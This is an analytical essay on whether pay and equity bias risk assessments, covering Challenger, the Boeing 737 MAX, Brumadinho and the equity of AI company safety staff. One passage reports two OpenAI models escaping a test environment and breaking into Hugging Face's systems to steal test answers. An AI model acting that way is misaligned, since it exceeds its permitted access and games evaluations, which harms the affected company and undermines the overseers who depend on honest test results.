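A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could separate selection from changes after hiring. Suppose that 50 percent of university toxicologists who will stay at their universities trust a positive cancer test in animals, compared with 40 percent of those who will later join companies. Three years after the move, the figure is still 50 percent among those who stayed but 25 percent among those who joined companies. A single survey at that point would show only the 25-point gap. The panel would show that 10 points of the gap existed before anyone moved and 15 appeared afterwards.

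The 15 points could still reflect evidence that people saw in their new jobs. Researchers could learn more by following those who later left industry. Someone who had learned something true about animal tests should still believe it after leaving, while a view that depended on the salary might fade. This would not be conclusive, because people get attached to their opinions, some keep shares in a former employer, and others leave because they have already changed their minds. The most useful cases would be people who had to leave for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a laboratory closing.

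Lynn, Slovic and colleagues, and Barke and Jenkins-Smith did not follow people in this way, and neither did the researchers who ran two large 2024 surveys of AI experts.

### AI researchers in companies and universities

No recent survey appears to report AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk separately for industry and academia. The best-known figures come from 2023, when 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. These figures combine researchers from every kind of employer, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. Some very high answers pulled the mean far above the median, so a comparison between sectors could look quite different depending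 on which measure it used.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared sectors in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, but deliberately did not ask for probabilities, which they think hide the uncertainty and diversity of researchers' views. They analysed answers given in June and July 2024 by 4,260 researchers who had written AI papers, about 77 percent of whom worked at universities or research organisations. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

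O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Hype was the answer for 7 percent of those at companies and 4 percent of those at universities, and jobs were the answer for 9 percent and 7 percent, respectively. Almost nobody at a company mentioned environmental harm, compared with 2 percent at universities. Across the whole sample, only about 3 percent named existential risk. The rest did not necessarily think it improbable, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation.

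O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether companies should need explicit permission from creators before training AI on their text or images, a question with a lot of money at stake for AI companies. Among researchers in industry, 43 percent said yes, compared with 47 percent of academics, and the difference was not statistically significant. The question concerns fairness more than danger, but the result counts against the idea that people in industry always favour their employers' interests.

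*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States between August and October 2024, drawing on authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Among those at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. The question concerns trust in companies, and someone can distrust them while thinking that the worst outcomes are unlikely. People inside companies may also know more about their employers' precautions.

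Other differences between the groups could matter as much as the employer. In the Pew survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36 percent of female experts, so the mix of men and women in each sector would affect any comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with the main AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning those ideas makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read about them.

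Neither sector comparison isolates the people with the largest stakes. A category such as "private companies" can include both a researcher who improves a retailer's recommendations and a safety researcher with millions of dollars in shares in a leading AI company. A more useful survey would record each person's estimate of the probability of a clearly defined harm, along with their role, equity and date of joining. Public statements by named employees of AI companies cannot replace such a survey, because those who choose to speak may be unusually worried or confident.

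## Engineering disasters and who paid the people who signed off

A survey can compare a company's staff with outsiders, but it seldom shows what an assessor and whoever paid for the assessment agreed or said to each other. After a disaster, investigators can demand contracts and emails and question people under oath. The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger also gathered risk estimates from people with different employers and ranks, much like a small survey.

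Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, and hot gas leaked through. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He noted the gap, cited by Bénabou, between engineers' estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle (about 1 in 100) and managers' (1 in 100,000). His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, also gives estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

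| Who gave the estimate | Who paid them | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| An independent engineer | NASA, as a consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | NASA | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne | The engines' manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | NASA | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers thought the engines about 33 times safer than NASA's engineers did, which is what an affiliation effect would produce. But NASA's managers thought them more than 300 times safer than NASA's engineers did, so rank mattered more than employer here. Feynman gathered some of the estimates in informal interviews and does not report how many people gave each one.

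NASA managers had evidence against their estimate that the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight. An Air Force range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful work could perhaps bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was about 1 in 4,000 if the managers' estimate was right, and 22 percent if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight.

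Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not decide between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, which would be strategic reporting, or they may have sincerely believed the figure.

### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters' motors, first advised NASA not to launch. On the afternoon of 27 January its engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch pad might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs what followed from testimony:

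1. At 8:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol's engineers began presenting their concerns to NASA by telephone. Cold rubber is stiffer, so the O-rings might seal too slowly. On the coldest previous flight, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past a seal than on any other. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below that temperature.
2. NASA's managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C).
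3. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with a sketch and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
4. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing, and a Thiokol vice president signed it.

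The engineers who objected and the managers who overruled them were on the same payroll, and Lund took both positions in one evening with no change in his pay. Being paid by Thiokol therefore cannot by itself explain why they disagreed or why Lund changed his position. Unlike the engineers, the managers were responsible for the company's relations with its customer, and the Rogers Commission concluded that they had reversed the recommendation "in order to accommodate a major customer".

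The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* reports analysts' estimates that Thiokol earned $300 million to $400 million a year from NASA. According to *Space Shuttle* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, Thiokol had been the only supplier of the motors since 1973 and was negotiating to sell NASA another 120 to 180. On 21 January, a week before the launch, NASA announced that it intended to find a second supplier, though the Los Angeles Times dates the announcement to late December. A NASA official told the newspaper that Thiokol was not pleased, and that the prospect of competition had helped to lower Thiokol's price.

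Thiokol denied that the talks had influenced the decision. Its spokesman said a rival would need at least five years to start taking business away, so Thiokol would keep the contract as long as the shuttle was flying. The GAO had the opposite worry, that a company with no competitors may have too little reason to find and fix faults. Thiokol's managers may have felt secure enough to leave a bad joint in service for years but still anxious to please NASA during a negotiation.

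Thiokol's fee gave it little direct reward for safety. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that from July 1983 the fee depended on keeping costs down, with penalties for late delivery or for an accident caused by the boosters. Thiokol stood to receive about $75 million. The penalty for an accident like Challenger's was $10 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm to Waive Profit on Shuttle Booster Repairs*. If the risk of such an accident were 1 percent, the expected penalty would be $100,000, too little to affect a decision of this size.

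But an accident would cost Thiokol far more than the penalty. After Challenger, NASA stopped production of the motors and suspended the contract talks. A manager who thought the joint was likely to fail the next morning would have had a strong commercial reason to delay the launch. The managers seem more likely to have persuaded themselves that the risk was acceptable than to have knowingly gambled on it.

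The managers' testimony fits Kunda's view that people need a plausible case for the conclusion they want. Mason said the managers had reconsidered tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of it. They also reasoned that a second ring would hold if the first failed. Mason said NASA's complaints had made little difference to him. Lund said Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that evening Thiokol was trying to prove the motor would fail, and it could not. He said he noticed the reversal only days later. These are the recollections of people under investigation, and they don't show what any manager stood to gain personally.

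### Vaughan's account: how damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the disaster could have happened without anyone trading safety for money, even half-consciously. In her account, engineers and managers found unexpected damage to the O-rings, analysed it, and concluded that the shuttle could fly with it. That decision became the standard for judging the next flight, so when somewhat worse damage appeared, they compared it with damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People followed NASA's procedures at each step and thought they were being careful.

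Vaughan also explains the launch-eve argument without assuming that managers deliberately put other interests ahead of safety. Engineers at NASA were expected to support their claims with numbers. Boisjoly strongly suspected a problem, but his evidence was a photograph of black grease, and when NASA's managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. His case was weak by the standards that Thiokol and NASA normally applied.

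The official record supports much of this. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol at first overlooked the flaw in the joint, then left it uncorrected, and eventually came to regard it as an acceptable flight risk. Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction for six flights in a row. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly in normal temperatures. The House Committee on Science and Technology noted that Thiokol had many chances to propose a minimum launch temperature in the year after the cold flight of January 1985.

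Hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the critical depth, but NASA officials treated the damage as reassuring and claimed a "safety factor" of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The designers meant the beam not to crack at all, so the crack means the design has failed.

Feynman found a similar drift in the main engines, which Rocketdyne made. At first, NASA certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. Cracks then appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit. Officials later argued that a cracked blade did not count as a failure unless it broke. Thiokol's contract cannot explain the drift in another company's engines. This favours Vaughan's account, although Rocketdyne also had to please NASA.

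Her account is less complete on the last half hour, when managers overturned a recommendation their own engineers had just made. Routine may explain why the engineers' evidence seemed weak, but Thiokol's managers were also on the phone with a customer who plainly wanted a different answer. Routine and customer pressure can work together. Money can determine the schedule, and the schedule can make it hard to stop each time a part comes back damaged. The House committee found that NASA's attempt to reach 24 flights a year had put pressure on the whole agency, and it accepted that Congress and the administration had helped create that pressure.

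Vaughan's account also differs from Bénabou's groupthink model, in which denial grows with people's stake in the project. If Vaughan is right, unpaid reviewers who sat through the same meetings for years would also have come to accept the damage, whereas Bénabou's model implies that they would have stayed more worried. The independent engineer's high estimate fits Bénabou's model better, but he was one person and had not spent years inside the programme.

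### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Boeing pays some employees who officially work for the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets large manufacturers run an Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of company staff who check designs and approve tests on the FAA's behalf. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, such units routinely do more than 90 percent of the certification work on large aircraft. Boeing's unit had about 1,000 members in 2022.

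The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, blamed mistaken technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives did not pass safety information to the FAA. In 2016 one of them raised a concern inside the company but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

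Several surveys asked these representatives about pressure from the company.

| Survey | Who ran it | Reported pressure or interference | Feared consequences for reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | About one in three | 29 percent |
| 2019 | Boeing | 40 percent | 37 percent |
| 2022 | An outside firm that Boeing hired | 14 percent | 24 percent |

The 2016 figures come from Bloomberg and from *From WSJ*, a forum post that reproduces part of a *Wall Street Journal* article. More than 80 percent of respondents to the 2016 survey also said they trusted the company's procedures for dealing with excessive pressure. The later figures are from Aviation Week. For 2019, AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* instead gives 44 percent for "undue pressure", perhaps because it counts answers to a different question.

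The fall from 40 to 14 percent may exaggerate the improvement, because the two surveys had different authors and different questions. The 2022 survey also asked for respondents' workplace and job, which could have made frightened employees less candid. In both years more people feared retaliation than one would like among those who stand in for a regulator, but a survey about pressure does not measure how often people gave in to it.

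In 2021 the FAA interviewed some of the representatives itself. It wrote to Boeing that the company's culture appeared to hinder them from "communicating openly with the FAA" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). One told the interviewers that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing", though it was unclear how typical the interviews were (HeraldNet, *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*). These accounts describe pressure on what people report, with little sign that the representatives had come to see the aircraft as safer.

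The FAA's own staff, whom Boeing does not pay, described similar pressure. Reuters journalist David Shepardson reports that, in a survey and focus groups from 2019 and 2020, FAA employees spoke of an unwritten rule to be "liberal-minded" about safety risks. Many said that companies complained to senior officials or to Congress about employees who got in the companies' way. Paying assessors a public salary therefore removes one source of pressure, but companies can still exert it in other ways.

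Some people on Boeing's payroll saw danger clearly. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, told its general manager in June 2018 that exhausted staff were cutting corners and that he would hesitate to put his family on a Boeing aeroplane. He recommended stopping the production line. According to Pierson's account in the House Transportation Committee's report, when he said the armed forces would stop work in such conditions, the general manager replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Production continued to rise, and Pierson retired in August. He had no part in designing MCAS, and it is unproven whether the problems he saw contributed to the crashes.

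### Bonuses and rules after the 737 MAX

Before the crashes, Boeing based its executives' annual bonuses mainly on cash flow, profit per share and revenue. These bonuses could influence the people who signed off on the FAA's behalf only indirectly, through the deadlines and budgets their managers set. In January 2020 the board offered a new chief executive, David Calhoun, a $7 million award that depended partly on returning the 737 MAX to service safely. Although the condition included safety, the award gave him a large financial stake in the regulator's decision.

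In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to assign expert advisers to the representatives at the largest manufacturers. Boeing told Aviation Week that each of its representatives now had a named contact at the agency. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* reports that the law also required a review of Boeing's safety culture. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million over allegations that managers in South Carolina had unduly pressured representatives. In 2022, the FAA renewed the company's authority for three years instead of the usual five.

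In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish representatives through salary decisions and the rankings used to decide who is laid off in a downturn. Representatives can face this pressure even if they own no shares and do not qualify for a bonus.

Boeing changed its bonuses only after another accident, in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That March, it made safety and quality count for 60 percent of the annual bonus score in its airliner business, where financial results had previously counted for 75 percent. The new formula rewards whatever Boeing measures as safety, so its effect depends on whether reporting a defect raises or lowers the score.

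The pressure continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations in the months around the panel accident. The agency said a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so the company could deliver it on time, although the representative had found that the plane did not meet standards.

### The margin at Brumadinho

The Brumadinho dam case differs from the other two because the client, Vale, could choose who certified the dam. The main number was the safety factor, the strength holding a dam in place divided by the load pushing it towards collapse. A dam fails when the factor drops below 1.

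The TÜV SÜD engineer who warned colleagues in May 2018 that the dam would not pass expected a safety factor below 1.3. In his message, which became evidence in Brazil's criminal investigation, he wrote that, strictly speaking, TÜV SÜD could not sign if the dam failed the test, and that the mine would then have to stop work immediately. He expected Vale to push the firm against the wall, as it always did, and ask whether it would sign anyway.

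TÜV SÜD calculated a safety factor of 1.09, a margin of 9 percent instead of 30. Potamos, a consultancy that had studied the dam earlier, had calculated 1.06, so the two firms broadly agreed about how strong the dam was. But TÜV SÜD's engineers lowered the pass mark, accepting 1.05 as sufficient, and certified the dam in June and again in September 2018. It collapsed in January 2019.

TÜV SÜD produced nearly the same number as its predecessor but judged it by a lower standard. If the firm had convinced itself that the dam was strong, we might have expected a much higher number. Together with the message, this makes strategic reporting more plausible than a sincere change of belief about the dam's strength. The engineers may still have convinced themselves that a thin margin was safe enough.

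The courts have not yet settled that question. In January 2020 prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and a federal court took over the case in 2023. The civil suit in Munich is also undecided.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry reached firmer conclusions about certifiers in its final report of September 2024. Fire had spread up the London tower block's cladding in June 2017 and killed 72 people. The British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, earned fees from the manufacturers whose products it assessed. The inquiry found that the board had failed to manage the conflict between keeping those customers and examining their products rigorously. It also found that the board was incompetent and that the cladding's manufacturer had concealed test results from it. A certifier may fail to press for missing data because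 it wants to keep a customer or because it does not know which data to ask for, so the inquiry's findings do not show how much of the failure was due to the fees.

### Nobody investigates the launches that went well

Investigators start with a failure and look backwards, which makes common conditions look like causes. In 2019, 40 percent of the Boeing representatives who answered the survey reported interference. If 40 percent of all sign-offs involved such pressure and it had no effect on safety, investigators would still find it before about four in every ten disasters. To show that pressure does harm, they would have to find it more often in sign-offs that led to failures than in sign-offs that turned out well, and hardly anyone takes sworn testimony about the ones that turned out well.

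Hindsight also makes the right answer look easier than it was. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six joints had held, so an engineer who predicted that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. If the sixth had also held, the launch-eve argument would probably have been recorded as another unfounded worry.

Witnesses also see their own decisions differently afterwards. Challenger's launch director told the commission that he would not have launched had he known about Thiokol's temperature limit. The House Committee on Science and Technology found no evidence that telling senior managers would have changed the outcome. It thought that poor technical decisions made over years had mattered more than the poor communication on one night. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's emphasis on communication and management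 has nevertheless dominated discussion of the accident.

The effect of pay is also hard to separate from the effects of schedules, hierarchy and fear of dismissal. Lund faced an impatient customer, a senior manager and a launch the next morning. Comparisons within a case help a little, since the Thiokol engineers had the same employer as the managers, and the FAA's staff faced industry pressure without industry salaries. But fear of losing a job can't be separated from money, because a salaried employee who loses the job loses the salary. An inspector with no bonus or shares may have more to lose from an unwelcome verdict than a wealthy executive who has both.

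## AI companies: what safety staff are paid and what they say about risk

Employees who assess risk at the leading AI companies can be very rich. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. At that price, its roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*).

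Most of them own much less than the average. At least 400 early hires held $100 million or more, and each of the seven founders held about $19.9 billion. It is unclear whether the $232 billion includes the founders' shares, which come to about $139 billion. If it does, the other employees hold an average of about $17.5 million each, and those outside the richest 400 average at most about $11 million. If it doesn't, the average for those outside the richest 400 could be as high as $39 million. None of these figures separates safety researchers from engineers or sales staff.

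Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first trading day, and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. More than half of their holdings therefore stay tied to the share price for longer. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth about $111 billion at the offering price.

The figures for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, instead measure new pay in a single year. In 2025 it gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares, as Fore reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, owns no equity in the company. Staff costs at its British arm came to about £2.3 million per person in 2025, according to the accounts given in Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*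 (2026). BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* puts salaries at £87 million and shares at £168 million, so about two-thirds of the pay was in shares.

OpenAI has not yet listed on a stock exchange, but its staff have been able to sell shares. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic employees had cashed out $14 billion. Employees who have sold shares keep the money whatever happens to the company, so these sales weaken the conflict of interest.

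Researchers at Google DeepMind receive shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, which also earns money from advertising and cloud computing. A delayed AI model should therefore affect the value of their shares less than it would affect the value of Anthropic's.

### What a halted release could cost an employee

If halting the release of a new model cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, an employee with $44 million in shares would lose $8.8 million and one with $11 million would lose $2.2 million. The smaller loss might matter more to the second employee, who has less to fall back on.

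A fall of that size is not unusual for a newly listed company. Anthropic's shares fell 21 percent in their first two days of trading, from an opening price of $111.50 to a close of $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee used to such swings may care less about one more, though having caused it may feel different.

Shares also give their owner some reason to be careful. Suppose that releasing the model might lead to a disaster that makes the shares worthless, and that halting the release would remove this danger but cost the employee $8.8 million. An employee who cared only about their $44 million in shares would want to halt the release if they put the chance of disaster above 20 percent. At 10 percent they would want to go ahead, because the disaster would cost them $4.4 million on average, half as much as the halt. Most people would consider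 a 10 percent chance of disaster far too high if the harm reached beyond the company.

### When OpenAI could take shares back

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported this in Vox in May of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

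Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize it, unless it had promised the same in return, and dropped that promise from its standard exit papers. That July, Anthropic said that some of its own past severance agreements had banned criticism and that it would not enforce the bans.

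Under these agreements, people can lose money for speaking out, which affects what they report rather than what they believe. The agreements also make the public record from before mid-2024 harder to interpret, because a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI's safety practices may have been satisfied with them or may have been protecting their shares.

Ordinary vesting still makes it expensive to leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He spoke out for slowing down the whole industry even though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which gave him a reason to keep quiet.

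### What employees say about the danger

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, and was not a safety researcher. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation statement, in which he says that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also alleges that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but "express fear privately", which would be strategic reporting. He named nobody, so outsiders cannot check this allegation. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

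Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He publicly agreed with Coxon and estimated a greater than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

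Hubinger was apparently worried before he had much money at stake. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that Hubinger, his former manager, had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since before language models made anyone rich. Selection can raise risk estimates inside a company as well as lower them, because some people join AI companies to work on a danger they already fear. This doesn't show whether Hubinger's estimate would be even higher if he owned no shares.

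Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so if Marks is right, the people with the largest stakes are the most worried. This is the reverse of NASA before the Challenger disaster, where managers were far more confident than engineers. But Marks was giving his impression, not survey results. Senior staff may also be more worried for reasons unrelated to their shares. They tend to have joined early, when most of the staff came from the AI safety community, and they may know more about what the newest models can do.

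In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow down AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

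Signing was therefore unlikely to get anyone into trouble with their employer. Altman said that OpenAI had even helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A slowdown across all companies would also threaten a signatory's shares less than one at their employer alone. Some signatories went further in their own words. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

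Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, and Hubinger said that his employer lacks a plan. Both actions are hard to explain as advertising. Some outsiders dismiss all such warnings that way, because a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is powerful. The joint statement is weaker evidence of what its signatories believe, because they gave up so little by signing it.

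### General alarm and verdicts on a particular model

Owning equity does not stop people from publicly giving alarming estimates of the danger from AI in general, but it may affect their judgement of whether a particular model is safe to release. That judgement affects the share price most directly.

Investors learn little new from a general warning about AI risk. Anthropic said in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies did not develop it responsibly, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A finding that next month's model is too dangerous to release would give investors new information and cost the company revenue.

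A person can also think that AI poses a serious risk over the next decade but that each model poses little. Suppose AI companies release 100 powerful models in ten years, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. A 10 percent risk over the decade then means a risk of about 0.1 percent per model. An assessor whose financial stake led them to put one model's risk at 0.01 percent would be wrong by a factor of ten, but could still give the same estimate for the decade. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported in September 2026 that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. That judgement is consistent with his estimate for the decade and isn't evidence of bias, but his candour about the decade doesn't rule out bias in how he judges individual models.

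Similarly, British toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests in general but were warier of those that found cancer. A safety researcher might likewise believe that AI is dangerous and that safety tests are valuable, but still find reasons to discount a bad result from their own company's model.

Such results often leave room for argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold had been crossed. An employee who wanted development to continue could probably have found a respectable argument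 that it had not, and Kunda expects motivated reasoning when people can find such arguments.

After the incident, OpenAI shut down the research model involved, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. So a company can stop work even when it has a large financial stake in continuing. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what each person who assessed the incident concluded, or how many shares they owned.

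Economists could study how becoming a separate listed company affected Moody's ratings by comparing them with S&P's ratings of the same bonds. A comparable test for AI would need people with different amounts of equity to assess the same model separately, before discussing it. If those with more equity consistently judged the risk to be lower, and other differences between the assessors did not explain this, that would be evidence that equity affects judgements of risk.

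Anthropic's structure is meant to protect safety decisions from shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could still join forces against the trust in a dispute, such as one over delaying a model for extra tests. Dissolving the trust would require the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Tallarita also thinks that employees' wealth could influence how they approach safety decisions, because those decisions will affect the share price.

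Amodei responded to such concerns on the day of the listing, saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure. He argued that the money from the listing made it easier to do the right thing. A company with more cash may be better able to afford a delay, but the listing also increased how much its shareholders can lose from one.

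Anthropic also tries to hire people who would put safety first. It reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate wrote online that they had answered honestly, saying they would not be happy. The question may put off some people who mainly want money. It may also reward people who can guess the desired answer, and some candidates reportedly pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching.

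### Why a worried employee might accept the shares

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He had spent years studying the dangers of AI at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. When he left, he wrote that the technology built by companies like Anthropic had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity given that risk. The reader argued that someone whose work might show that a model is unsafe should first make sure that such a finding would not cost them a fortune.

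Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that equity could bias a safety evaluation, or make the best decision for a shareholder different from the best decision for the world. He thought that refusing equity would remove much of the problem, but not all of it, because an employee might also stay quiet to protect their salary.

He still planned to accept the shares because he did not want to turn down such a large sum casually. He could give much of it away, and he also valued security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and being able to help his family. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were selfish.

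He was also unsure what rule he would be promoting by refusing equity. If companies paid safety staff in cash of equal value, as some critics favour, nobody would have to choose between equity and fair pay. But if companies kept paying in shares and safety staff felt obliged to refuse them, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more powerful, and researchers who care about both safety and money might choose that work instead. This argument becomes stronger as equity becomes a larger part of pay.

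Carlsmith said he would keep thinking about the matter and might give up the equity later. By then, however, he will have held a stake for some time. His estimate of the danger may have fallen, as Akerlof and Dickens's model predicts, and like Islam's café visitors he may misremember his earlier estimate. He has some protection against this because he published his views in detail before he joined. If his estimate falls, he and others can compare it with the old one and ask what new evidence explains the change.

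Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said they noticed almost no effect of their equity when they argued for things that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. The experiments support that reply, since Moore and colleagues' advisers greatly underestimated their own bias. The employee also said that colleagues, status and a stable job probably biased them much more than equity did. The experiments support this too, because advisers on a flat fee also favoured their clients.

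### Money promised to charity

Some employees plan to give most of their shares to charity. This reduces what they personally stand to lose, but they still have a conflict of interest if they care about the charities, because a fall in the share price would leave less to donate.

Anthropic has added to some employees' donations. According to one employee, relatively early staff could donate up to half their equity and the company would add three times as much, while later staff could donate up to a quarter and the company would match it. The table uses the same $44 million holding and fall of a fifth as before, and assumes the company also contributes shares.

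| What the employee does | Employee's own loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $8.8 million | Nothing |
| Pledges 80 percent, unmatched | $1.8 million | $7.0 million |
| Gives half, and the company adds three times as much | $4.4 million | $17.6 million |

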